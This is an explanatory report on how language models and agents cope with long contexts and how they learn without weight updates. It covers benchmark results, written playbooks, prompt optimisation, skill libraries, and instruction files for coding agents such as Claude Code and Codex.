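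In the simplest test, models had to copy a list rather than search for an answer. The list repeated one word, such as "apple", up to 10,000 times, with a single "apples" somewhere in it. All the models got worse as the list grew. Some kept writing "apple" until they reached their output limit, and others produced words that were not in the list. The output grows with the input, so the test partly measures how long a model can write without a mistake.

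### Length without distraction

In most of Chroma's tests, a model could fail because it didn't find the relevant text or because other text distracted it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out both explanations in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted filler between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they had the model recite each problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

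The filler in that experiment consisted of essays. The researchers then ran three controls on Llama and Mistral 7B, another small model:

| Control | What it removes | Loss of accuracy with 30,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Blank spaces instead of essays | Nearly all distraction | At least 7 points, and 48 in one case |
| Software blocks attention to the filler | All distraction | 7.9 to 50 points |
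| Blank spaces first, then the information right before the question | The distance between information and question | Up to 20 points |

Masking the filler blocked the model from attending to it. The model could then attend only to the words in the short version, and the only difference was that they were further apart. Accuracy still fell, so distraction can't be the only cause.

Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% across their experiments, but some large commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still added up variables perfectly but lost 7 points on arithmetic word problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on those problems. The masking experiment used only the two small models because it requires access to a model's internals.

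The researchers partly recovered the lost accuracy by having the model copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a fresh context that contained only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on the word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only when the model can find the right information to copy.

### Possible causes

One possible cause is that a longer context spreads attention over more tokens. The shares of attention add up to one, so each new token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose the relevant token has a match score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, and exp(8) is about 2,981, so the relevant token gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 others, 3% among 100,000 and 0.3% among a million. A near-match with a score of 7 takes as much attention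 as about 1,100 irrelevant tokens, which may be why the sentences Chroma added lowered accuracy so much. But longer inputs need not dilute attention this badly, because a transformer has many separate attention units and can learn sharper matches in training. With a score of 12.6, the relevant token would get 75% of the attention even among 100,000 others.

Dilution can't explain the losses under masking, because the models attended to the same number of tokens as in the short version. Position could explain them, since earlier research that Du and colleagues cite found that models use material at the beginning or end of an input better than material in the middle. Chroma saw no such pattern when models searched for a hidden sentence, but in its copying test, models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early.

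Position effects may in turn come from training on shorter texts. A text of 8,000 tokens contains 7,000 pairs of tokens that are 1,000 apart, but only 100 pairs that are 7,900 apart and none that are 20,000 apart. Training on such texts gives a model little practice at connecting distant tokens. Developers can stretch the window afterwards, as Chroma did when it extended the Qwen models from about 33,000 tokens to 131,000. Du and colleagues favour the training explanation, which they take from earlier work on biases that models acquire in training. It fits the masking result well, but dilution over thousands of blank spaces is a more likely cause of the losses when the information came right before the question, so both mechanisms may contribute.

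### What newer models have repaired

Amodei also attributed the drop in accuracy to training on short inputs, and he considered it an engineering problem. If he is right, the drop should shrink as companies train on longer inputs. Developers usually measure it with MRCR, a test that hides several similar items in a long conversation. For example, the user might request eight different stories about a lighthouse, scattered among other requests, and then ask the model to reproduce the fifth. The model has to find all the stories and keep track of their order.

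These are developers' own scores on the version with eight items. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, reported those for the Claude and Gemini models, and the software developer Simon Willison reported those for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Released | At a shorter length | At or near a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not given | 18.5% |
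| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not given | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million |

Gemini 3 Pro lost two thirds of its score between 128,000 tokens and a million. Ten months later, Astra lost less than four points between the two longest ranges. For this kind of retrieval, the drop in accuracy within a million tokens has almost disappeared in the best model, without any learning on the job. That is good evidence for Amodei's view, although we can't tell from the scores which changes to the models produced the gain.

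Progress has not been steady. In May 2026, SoylentNews reported scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, without stating the input length. If it was a million tokens, the newer Opus did much worse than the older one. Companies also choose which results to publish. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) introduced an independent Stanford leaderboard that includes MRCR, partly because few outsiders had tested recent models thoroughly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a successor to Astra in November 2026.

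The size of the context window is a separate limit from accuracy within it. SoylentNews attributes the usual limit of a million tokens largely to attention, which takes four times as much computation when the input doubles. By that rule, a six-month text record of 12.5 million tokens would require about 156 times as much attention computation as a million tokens. The startup Subquadratic says it has avoided this growth and offers a 12-million-token window. By its own measurements, it scored 83 on MRCR and 92.1% on finding hidden text at 12 million tokens.

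### Finding a sentence and using experience

In MRCR, the answer appears word for word in the conversation, and the question identifies it. Lessons from experience are usually harder to find. Suppose the invoicing firm puts a year of corrections in the context and the model has to bill a new kind of customer. No single correction contains the answer, so the model has to recognise which of several hundred are relevant, discard those that later ones replaced, and work out what the rest have in common. Small error rates also add up, as on CL-bench. At 96% accuracy per item, a model would get all of twenty independent items right only 44% of the time.

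Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested models on work that is closer to this. Their 15 office tasks require an agent to gather information with tools, for example by reading emails and course pages to compile an exam timetable. They kept the instructions the same and increased the amount of material that the agent had to read, with 75 runs at each length. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

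| Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Some of the decline at 256,000 tokens happened because the text no longer fit in the context window. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek V3.2 one of 130,000, so the software had to drop the oldest text. This doesn't explain the decline in Gemini 3 Flash, whose window holds over a million tokens. Its success rate had fallen by two thirds by 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of that capacity.

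Besides missing information, agents stopped searches early, recorded values incorrectly and forgot instructions, such as an order not to change the column names in a file. In one run, the agent had to find all products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200, but it stopped after reading the first 100 and finding none. Another agent correctly read a vibration measurement of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

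LOCA-bench does not isolate the effect of length as well as Du and colleagues' study did. A timetable for more courses has more entries, and one wrong entry fails the whole task, so even a model that was equally reliable at every length would score lower with more material. The models tested are also about a year old, and Astra's gains in retrieval may carry over to such work. Until someone repeats the test with newer models, the evidence for Amodei's prediction is strong for finding text and much weaker for using it.

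Keeping material out of the context helped more than most other remedies. Zeng and colleagues let the model write a program that read the records and returned only the result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. A program can go through every page of a product list without skipping any. But the model must specify in advance what to look for, so this method suits collecting facts better than finding an unexpected pattern in a year of corrections.

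### What compaction loses

An agent that works for days will fill any context window. The usual solution is compaction. When the agent's history reaches a set length, the model summarises it and the software replaces the history with the summary. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* describes a built-in version that Anthropic released with that model. Compaction lets the agent continue and gives it a shorter input, which should reduce context rot.

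In LOCA-bench, compaction made little difference. With it, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Flash each completed two more of the 75 runs, and GPT-5.2 completed two fewer. Changes that small could easily be due to chance. Compaction did let DeepSeek process far more than its context window holds, about 1.5 million tokens per task instead of 191,000, but the extra work rarely led to success.

The model has to write the summary before it is clear which details it will need. For example, the discount rule's exception for freight seems minor until the next invoice includes freight. Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary replaces an earlier one. If every round kept 90% of the remaining details that matter, only 59% would be left after five rounds. Once the software has deleted the original text, the agent can't check what the summary left out.

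OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces an alternative for Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, Astra keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows. During a long debugging session, it can look up why the first fix failed. This preserves the details, but the agent has to search for them, and it does so only if it has some sign that the earlier windows contain something useful, as with the record of Brandt's prices.

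### Several tasks in one context

A model can also fail to apply a lesson that is still in its context because other lessons interfere with it. Suppose a prompt contains two examples of the rule *y* = 2*x*, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by two of *y* = 5*x*, (1, 5) and (2, 10). A model that fits a single rule to all four by least squares gets *y* = 3.5*x*, which is wrong for both tasks. To answer correctly, it has to recognise which examples belong together and which task the new question comes from. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) extends the theory of in-context learning to prompts like this one and examines how well a model retains one task after it has seen others. Freezing the weights prevents catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, since nothing overwrites them, but it does not prevent this kind of interference.

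An older experiment shows that putting more material in context can lower accuracy. *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner* (2024) gave models written summaries of many categories and had them sort texts into those categories. Models with every summary in context, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose window was far from full, did much worse than a system in which a separate component first picked out the most relevant categories. Even that system was less accurate than a model fine-tuned on all the categories together, so better selection did not remove the advantage of training in this experiment.

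The arrangement of examples in the context also affects accuracy. In *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught language models several tasks in sequence within the context. Each task was a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it, so learning a task meant learning a table of probabilities. People usually remember material better when they spread out their practice, and some of the models did too. These models retained tasks best when the gap between practice sessions was neither too short nor too long.

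Kang and colleagues conclude that context can support continual learning without the catastrophic forgetting that weight updates cause. Their tasks are too simple to establish this for a job, where a lesson may be a procedure with exceptions. Mamba and RWKV, which use alternatives to ordinary attention that need less computation, had especially human-like patterns of retention but remembered less than transformers, so resembling human memory was not an advantage in itself. The benefit of spacing also depends on someone arranging the practice, but an accountant's corrections arrive in whatever order the mistakes occur. An agent could still use spacing by periodically copying its most important rules back into the context.

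## Agents that write their own procedures

An agent that keeps only a record of its corrections has to reinterpret them each time it starts a task. It can save that effort by writing a procedure once and reusing it. If its procedures build on one another, the agent's learning could compound while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have tested this since 2023, first in a video game and later on office and financial tasks.

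### Programs that call earlier programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Players have to make the tools in order, because they need a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 with frozen weights and controlled its character by writing short programs.

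GPT-4 proposes each task to suit what the character owns and has already done. Software searches a library of programs for the five whose descriptions best match the task and puts them in the context. GPT-4 then writes a new program, which may call the stored ones, and the software runs it in the game. If the program crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message. If it runs but falls short, the game reports why, for example that a stone shovel needs two more sticks. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests a correction. Once the task succeeds, the software adds the program to the library. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another task.

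A program that makes a stone shovel can call one that mines stone and another that makes sticks. A later program can then make a shovel with a single line of code, so GPT-4 does not have to write those steps again. Procedures compound in this way because one that was once a whole task becomes a step in the next.

The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. To measure how much the library contributed, Wang and colleagues removed it. The agent still made progress, but tended to level off in the later stages. These are the average numbers of rounds it needed to reach each level of tool, over three runs:

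| Level | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 7 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond | 102, in one run of three | Not reached in 160 |

The library made little difference to the first tools and more to the later ones, which is the pattern compounding would produce. But with three runs each, one success against none at the diamond level could easily be chance.

The researchers then emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four new tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, the agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 and took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, another agent program, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with the library.

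So the library saved the agent about a third of the rounds on tasks it could mostly manage anyway. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about Minecraft in training, and the agent relied on that knowledge to choose its tasks. Byrnes would call this recombining familiar ideas. Voyager therefore shows that a frozen model can build new procedures from earlier ones, but not that it can learn a subject whose basic concepts are new to it.

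Minecraft also suits this method unusually well. A stored program runs the same way every time, whereas a model has to reinterpret a written instruction at each use and may skip a step. Errors appear within seconds and are usually easy to trace, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The researchers also gave GPT-4 ready-made commands for actions like mining and crafting, so it didn't have to learn to control the character's movements.

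Two other experiments show how much depended on these conditions. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on whether a task had succeeded, the agent found 73% fewer items. When they replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order, it found 93% fewer, because some tasks were too hard to attempt early. An invoicing assistant can't choose the order in which problems arrive, and a customer's complaint may come months after the mistake.

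### Playbooks and context collapse

Many workplace procedures involve judgement and are hard to write as programs, so an agent has to keep them as text. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes ACE, a method for building a written playbook of lessons. ACE divides the work into three roles, which the same frozen model can perform in turn.

The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries helped and which misled it. The reflector reads the attempt and any information about the outcome, such as an error message or the right answer, and draws a lesson. The curator turns the lesson into a few small edits. Ordinary software then applies the edits to the playbook and removes near-duplicate entries. Each entry has its own number and a count of how often it has helped or misled.

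Suppose the invoicing assistant has this playbook:

| Entry | Lesson | Helped | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take 2% off goods paid for within ten days, but never off freight | 41 | 0 |
| 2 | Credit returned goods at the price the customer actually paid | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | Brandt companies have special prices and get no discount | 3 | 0 |

The assistant charges full freight twice on an order that arrives in two deliveries, and the accountant tells it that freight applies once per order. In some earlier methods, the model would now rewrite the whole playbook to include this lesson, perhaps as "Apply the correct discounts and credits, watch for customers with special terms, and check freight charges." This is true, but it drops the 2%, the ten days and Brandt's name. The next rewrite starts from this version, so it can't restore them.

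Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that rewrites its notes after every task. At one step the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it achieved without notes. Compaction loses details in a similar way, but it responds to a full context window, and these notes were far smaller than a typical window.

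With ACE, the curator would write only a fourth entry: "Charge freight once per order, even if the goods arrive in several deliveries." The software would append it and leave the first three unchanged. With itemised edits, a lesson can still be wrong, but the mistake no longer puts all the others at risk.

On the standard tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like email and payments, the average score was 53.3 without a playbook, 56.9 when the model rewrote the playbook as a whole, and 70.3 when it made itemised edits. Most of ACE's gain on these tasks therefore came from preserving what the agent had already written.

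### How ACE depends on feedback

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the reflector needs to know about the outcome. They built playbooks from training tasks, with and without access to the right answers, and then tested them on new tasks of the same kind. The model throughout was DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld here includes a harder set of tasks as well as the standard ones:

| Test | No playbook | Playbook built with right answers | Playbook built without them |
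|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula, calculations from financial reports | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| FiNER, labelling items in financial reports | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |

In AppWorld, the agent writes code, and the apps return an error if something is wrong. The agent can learn from these errors almost as well as from the right answers. In FiNER, the model chooses among 139 labels and gets no feedback when it chooses the wrong one, so a playbook built without the right answers was almost useless. When the agent built its playbook during the test, again without answers, its accuracy fell to 67.3%, below its score with no playbook, apparently because it had recorded its own mistakes as lessons.

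A playbook can still help when some of its lessons are harmful. In another FiNER test, the researchers told the reflector to give a harmful lesson on every fifth example, and accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the score without a playbook only when every example produced a harmful lesson. Occasional errors seem to matter little as long as most lessons come from reliable feedback, which is one reason the accountant's corrections are valuable.

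The gain also varies with the model. Zhang and colleagues expect weaker models to gain less because their reflections contain more errors. Llama 3.3 70B fits this expectation, gaining only 2.4 points on FiNER. But newer models do not necessarily gain more from keeping a playbook. GPT-5.1 gained 6 points on the standard AppWorld tasks, while the older DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 17 from about the same starting score.

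These results are good evidence that an agent can acquire lessons and apply them to similar tasks, but weaker evidence that earlier lessons help it learn later ones. ACE's entries are mostly independent of one another, and the tests didn't measure whether an agent with the first fifty entries learned the next fifty any faster.

### What GEPA's comparison with training shows

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of learning directly with weight updates. Their method, also called GEPA, improves a prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks. A model then reads the transcripts, scores and any comments, such as a list of requirements an answer failed to meet, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a separate validation set.

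A search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to get stuck making small changes to one idea. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that scores highest on at least one validation task, except those that another prompt makes redundant. If one prompt leads on six of ten tasks and another on the remaining four, GEPA picks the first for revision 60% of the time and the second 40%. Across four kinds of task, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

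One of the prompts was for the second search in a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original was a one-line request for a query. GEPA replaced it with instructions to search for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times, then changes the weights to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each kind of task:

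| Task | Original model | After GRPO | With GEPA's prompt | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Using an outside model without revealing private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
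| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six tasks with far fewer attempts. It used most of those attempts to choose between prompts. It found its best prompts after learning from between 79 and 737 attempts.

This is strong evidence that revising a model's instructions can improve its performance faster than reinforcement learning when trials are few, but much weaker evidence that it can replace training. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so 24,000 doesn't show how much training could eventually improve the model. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA, which suggests that this training run was not very effective. The researchers trained an adapter rather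 than the full weights, though they report a similar result when they trained all of them.

GEPA also received more information about each failure. It read comments such as "the answer omitted the second requirement", while the training method received only a score. Part of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from the written feedback rather than from storing the lesson as text. A fairer test would give the same comments to a method that changes the weights.

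GEPA's largest gains came on the two search tasks, where clearer instructions could help a model use abilities it already had. On competition mathematics, where the task presumably needed little explanation but the model often failed, GRPO raised the score by 10.7 points and GEPA by 4.7. This is the expected result if instructions mainly direct a model's existing skills while training can also strengthen them. But the mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the difference may not be reliable.

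The prompts contained useful information about the tasks themselves. With no further learning, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0 when the researchers gave it the prompts written for Qwen3 8B.

### One prompt for several jobs

A worker also has to learn different kinds of task one after another, which is harder to do with a single prompt than learning one kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, taught Qwen3 8B to use software tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, then to answer biology questions. After the biology stage, GEPA's prompt scored 25.1 points lower on the financial questions than it had before that stage. Revising the prompt for biology had overwritten advice that was still necessary for the financial questions, so a form of catastrophic forgetting can occur in text too.

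Liu and colleagues' alternative, EFRE, keeps a collection of prompts instead of one. Each prompt has a small set of recent examples that it handled well. When EFRE revises a prompt for a new task, it tests the revision on those examples and rejects it if the score falls too far. After a rejection, EFRE tries to adapt another prompt in the same way, and it writes a new one only if no existing prompt can be adapted without too large a drop. When a question arrives, the model chooses one prompt to answer it.

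These are the changes in score, in percentage points, for EFRE with 20 old examples per prompt, and for GEPA and GRPO on the same sequence:

| Method | Gain on tool use | Gain on financial questions | Gain on biology | Change on the two earlier tasks during the biology stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +1.1 | +30.5 | +4.6 | −11.8 |
| GRPO | +10.3 | +39.5 | +20.6 | −8.3 |
| EFRE | +8.6 | +44.6 | +19.5 | −0.3 |

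Here GRPO gained more than GEPA on every new task, whereas Agrawal and colleagues, using the same base model, found the opposite on most of their tasks. The better method evidently depends on the tasks and on how well the researchers set up each method. EFRE's result is more encouraging for text-based methods, since it nearly matched or exceeded GRPO on each task and caused far less forgetting.

EFRE ended with 7 prompts when Qwen wrote the revisions and 19 when a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, wrote them. Between 42% and 56% of the test questions went to prompts that at least two tasks used, so some of what the system learned was general enough to share. But the model uses only one prompt for each question, and the prompts can't call one another as Voyager's programs do. A sequence of three tasks is also too short to show whether learning gets faster as the collection grows.

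### What happens as a library grows

*Decoupling Memory from Context* tracked ACE's accuracy as its playbook grew. The researchers ran ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 and limited the playbook to 80,000 tokens so that it would fit in the context window. ACE's validation score peaked after 200 of the 1,000 training examples on FiNER and after 300 of 500 on Formula. Accuracy then levelled off or declined as the playbook approached the limit.

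Context rot may be part of the reason, but ACE may also have run out of useful lessons. In their own FiNER tests with DeepSeek, Zhang and colleagues got almost the same accuracy with the playbook limited to 10,000 tokens (78.6%) or 100,000 (78.3%). Accuracy should have been noticeably higher with the shorter limit if length alone were the problem, or with the longer one if there were many more lessons to learn. A playbook for a narrow task can reasonably stop improving once it covers the common mistakes.

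The same paper proposes GraphMemory, which stores each lesson separately and links lessons that are useful together. For each question, the model picks a few lessons from a short index, and software follows the links to fetch related ones. A link from Harlow's record to Brandt's terms would solve the search problem described earlier, but only if the model had already added it.

GraphMemory improved more slowly than ACE but for longer, reaching its best validation score after 700 examples on FiNER and 500 on Formula. It still ended up behind on the final tests:

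| Test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | No lessons | ACE | GraphMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 70% | 85% | 81% |
| FiNER | 75% | 78% | 75% |

On FiNER, a thousand examples produced no gain on new questions. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 72% to 77% with GraphMemory. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and these small differences may not hold up. Even so, a curve that keeps rising during learning is not enough to show that an agent is becoming more competent.

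*SkillFlow* (2026) tests reuse more directly. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, it has 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family share the same workflow, and the agent starts each family with an empty library and revises its skills as it goes. The gains were "selective rather than universal". Stronger models wrote compact procedures they could reuse, while weaker ones often accumulated scattered skills and failed to reuse them. How useful a library becomes therefore depends partly on the frozen model that writes it, so better training before release can make learning in text more effective afterwards.

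Finding the right procedure also gets harder as a library grows. The survey cites an experiment in which performance declined as the library grew to between 64 and 128 skills, when the agent had to choose from a single undivided list. An agent that added one skill every working day would reach that size in three to six months. Other systems search collections of up to 80,000 skills, but a collection's size doesn't show that its skills build on one another. The survey also cites SkillLearnBench, in which agents that had to write useful skills for 20 tasks performed far worse than people.

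An agent might also learn to write better procedures. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the agent revise its own method of writing notes instead of following ACE's fixed steps. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task, and the paper reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. An agent that became better at taking notes would learn each later job faster, which would be a form of compounding. To show this, researchers would have to carry the improved method over to a series of unfamiliar jobs and measure whether each took fewer attempts than the last.

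## Instruction and skill files in coding agents

Programmers already rely on external memory when they use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A codebase records much of what an agent needs, but it may not show which of two test commands the team prefers or which folder nobody should edit. Developers put that information in text files that the agent reads before it starts work.

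### From today's correction to tomorrow's session

Both agents use three kinds of file. This is how they worked in mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and related pages:

| File | Who writes it | What the agent reads at the start of a session |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, AGENTS.md in Codex) | Developers, sometimes starting from the agent's draft | In Claude Code, the whole file; in Codex, up to 32 kilobytes in total by default |
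| Memory notes | The agent | In Claude Code, the start of an index that points to longer notes |
| Skills | Developers, software companies or the agent | Each skill's name and description |

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts that the agent can run. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that the agent loads the full instructions only when it uses the skill. Anthropic estimates that each skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, so a hundred unused skills take up about 10,000 tokens.

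Suppose a developer corrects Claude Code for installing packages with npm when the team uses pnpm. The agent decides whether to save a note about this, unless the developer explicitly asks it to remember. If it saves one, the next session on that computer starts with the note in context. The notes stay on one machine, so to reach colleagues' agents, the developer has to add the rule to the project's CLAUDE.md and share the file along with the code. Anthropic recommends adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

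In Codex, memory notes are off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, once a developer turns them on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while and then extracts notes from it in the background. It skips very short sessions, so a quick correction might leave no note. OpenAI advises teams to use AGENTS.md for any rule that must always apply.

Saving a rule in a file does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in the conversation as a message, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow it strictly, especially if an instruction is vague or conflicts with another. If a step must happen every time, such as running the tests before saving a change, developers can have ordinary software run it instead.

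### Do instruction files help?

More than 60,000 open-source projects include an instruction file for agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help agents complete coding tasks. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 from 11 popular projects that had none. The agents were Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 Mini in OpenAI's Codex, and a small Qwen model in Alibaba's Qwen Code.

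Each agent attempted every task without an instruction file and with one that a model had written. On the less-known projects, it also tried the developers' own file. These are the average changes compared with having no file:

| Instruction file | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, popular projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Model-written, less-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, less-known projects | +2.4% | +19% |

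None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. In a direct comparison, the developers' files did better than the model-written ones, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence, because it was one of four comparisons.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which raised the cost. Three of the four models included a project overview in nearly all the files they wrote, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

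The model-written files were at a disadvantage because each agent wrote its file before attempting any task. The agent had only looked through the code, so its file mostly contained what another agent could find the same way. Stronger models did not write consistently better files, which would make sense if there was little useful information to add. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether notes based on experience with tasks would help.

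It may also underestimate how much the developers' files help. Agents were graded on whether their code passed functional tests, so they got no credit for following the team's style. The tasks on the less-known projects also came with unusually detailed descriptions, which may have left less for the files to add. The evidence on cost is also mixed, since *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which instruction files made Codex agents more efficient.

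### Human-written and self-written skills

Skill folders usually contain more detailed procedures than instruction files do. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested them on 87 tasks in eight fields, including laboratory analysis, finance and software. Experts supplied skills for general kinds of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. Ordinary software checked the results.

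Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Short, focused skills helped much more than exhaustive ones, which added less than a point. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have probably learned more of the procedures in training.

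The researchers then tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. A model first read a task and wrote a skill for it without solving it. The agent then started afresh and attempted the task with that skill:

| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
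| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The quality of the writing explains only part of the 26 to 36 point gap between self-written and human-written skills. In a sample of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found 10 in which the agent never opened its self-written skill. An unopened skill should have no effect, so if those runs were typical, something else in the experiment must have lowered the scores. Missing runs could account for about three points at most. In one Claude Code run, the agent was still writing the skill when the run ended.

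Some self-written skills caused mistakes. One task required calculating the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without checking and got the mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. The researchers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the task may have been ambiguous.

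Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the 16.6-point average gain from human-written skills is probably higher than a firm would see on ordinary work. In practice, agents may also have to find the right skill in a large library, while most experiments provide only the relevant ones. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would test agents with a full library and with memories from earlier work.

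### Tests on other tasks and newer models

Other researchers have also found little benefit from skills that models write without practice. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) compared skills on financial tasks, with 5,280 runs in each condition. The average score was 0.366 without a skill, 0.371 with a self-written one and 0.528 with a curated one. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which appears to use the same tasks, found that agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model. Failure to load the skills therefore can't explain why they helped so little.

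The curated skills helped most when they included tested programs for difficult calculations. They raised the score by 0.278 on building portfolios but by only 0.054 on analysing companies. On the calculation-heavy tasks, the agents may have lacked a reliable way to calculate rather than judgement about what to write down. In a separate experiment on 56 data-science tasks, *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit from model-written skills.

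In most of these experiments, the model wrote the skill without trying the task first. Another copy of the model already has nearly all the information the first copy could write down, except what the first copy found while reading the task. A human expert can add information that neither copy has. The gap between model-written and human-written skills might therefore close if models could test the skills they write and learn from the results.

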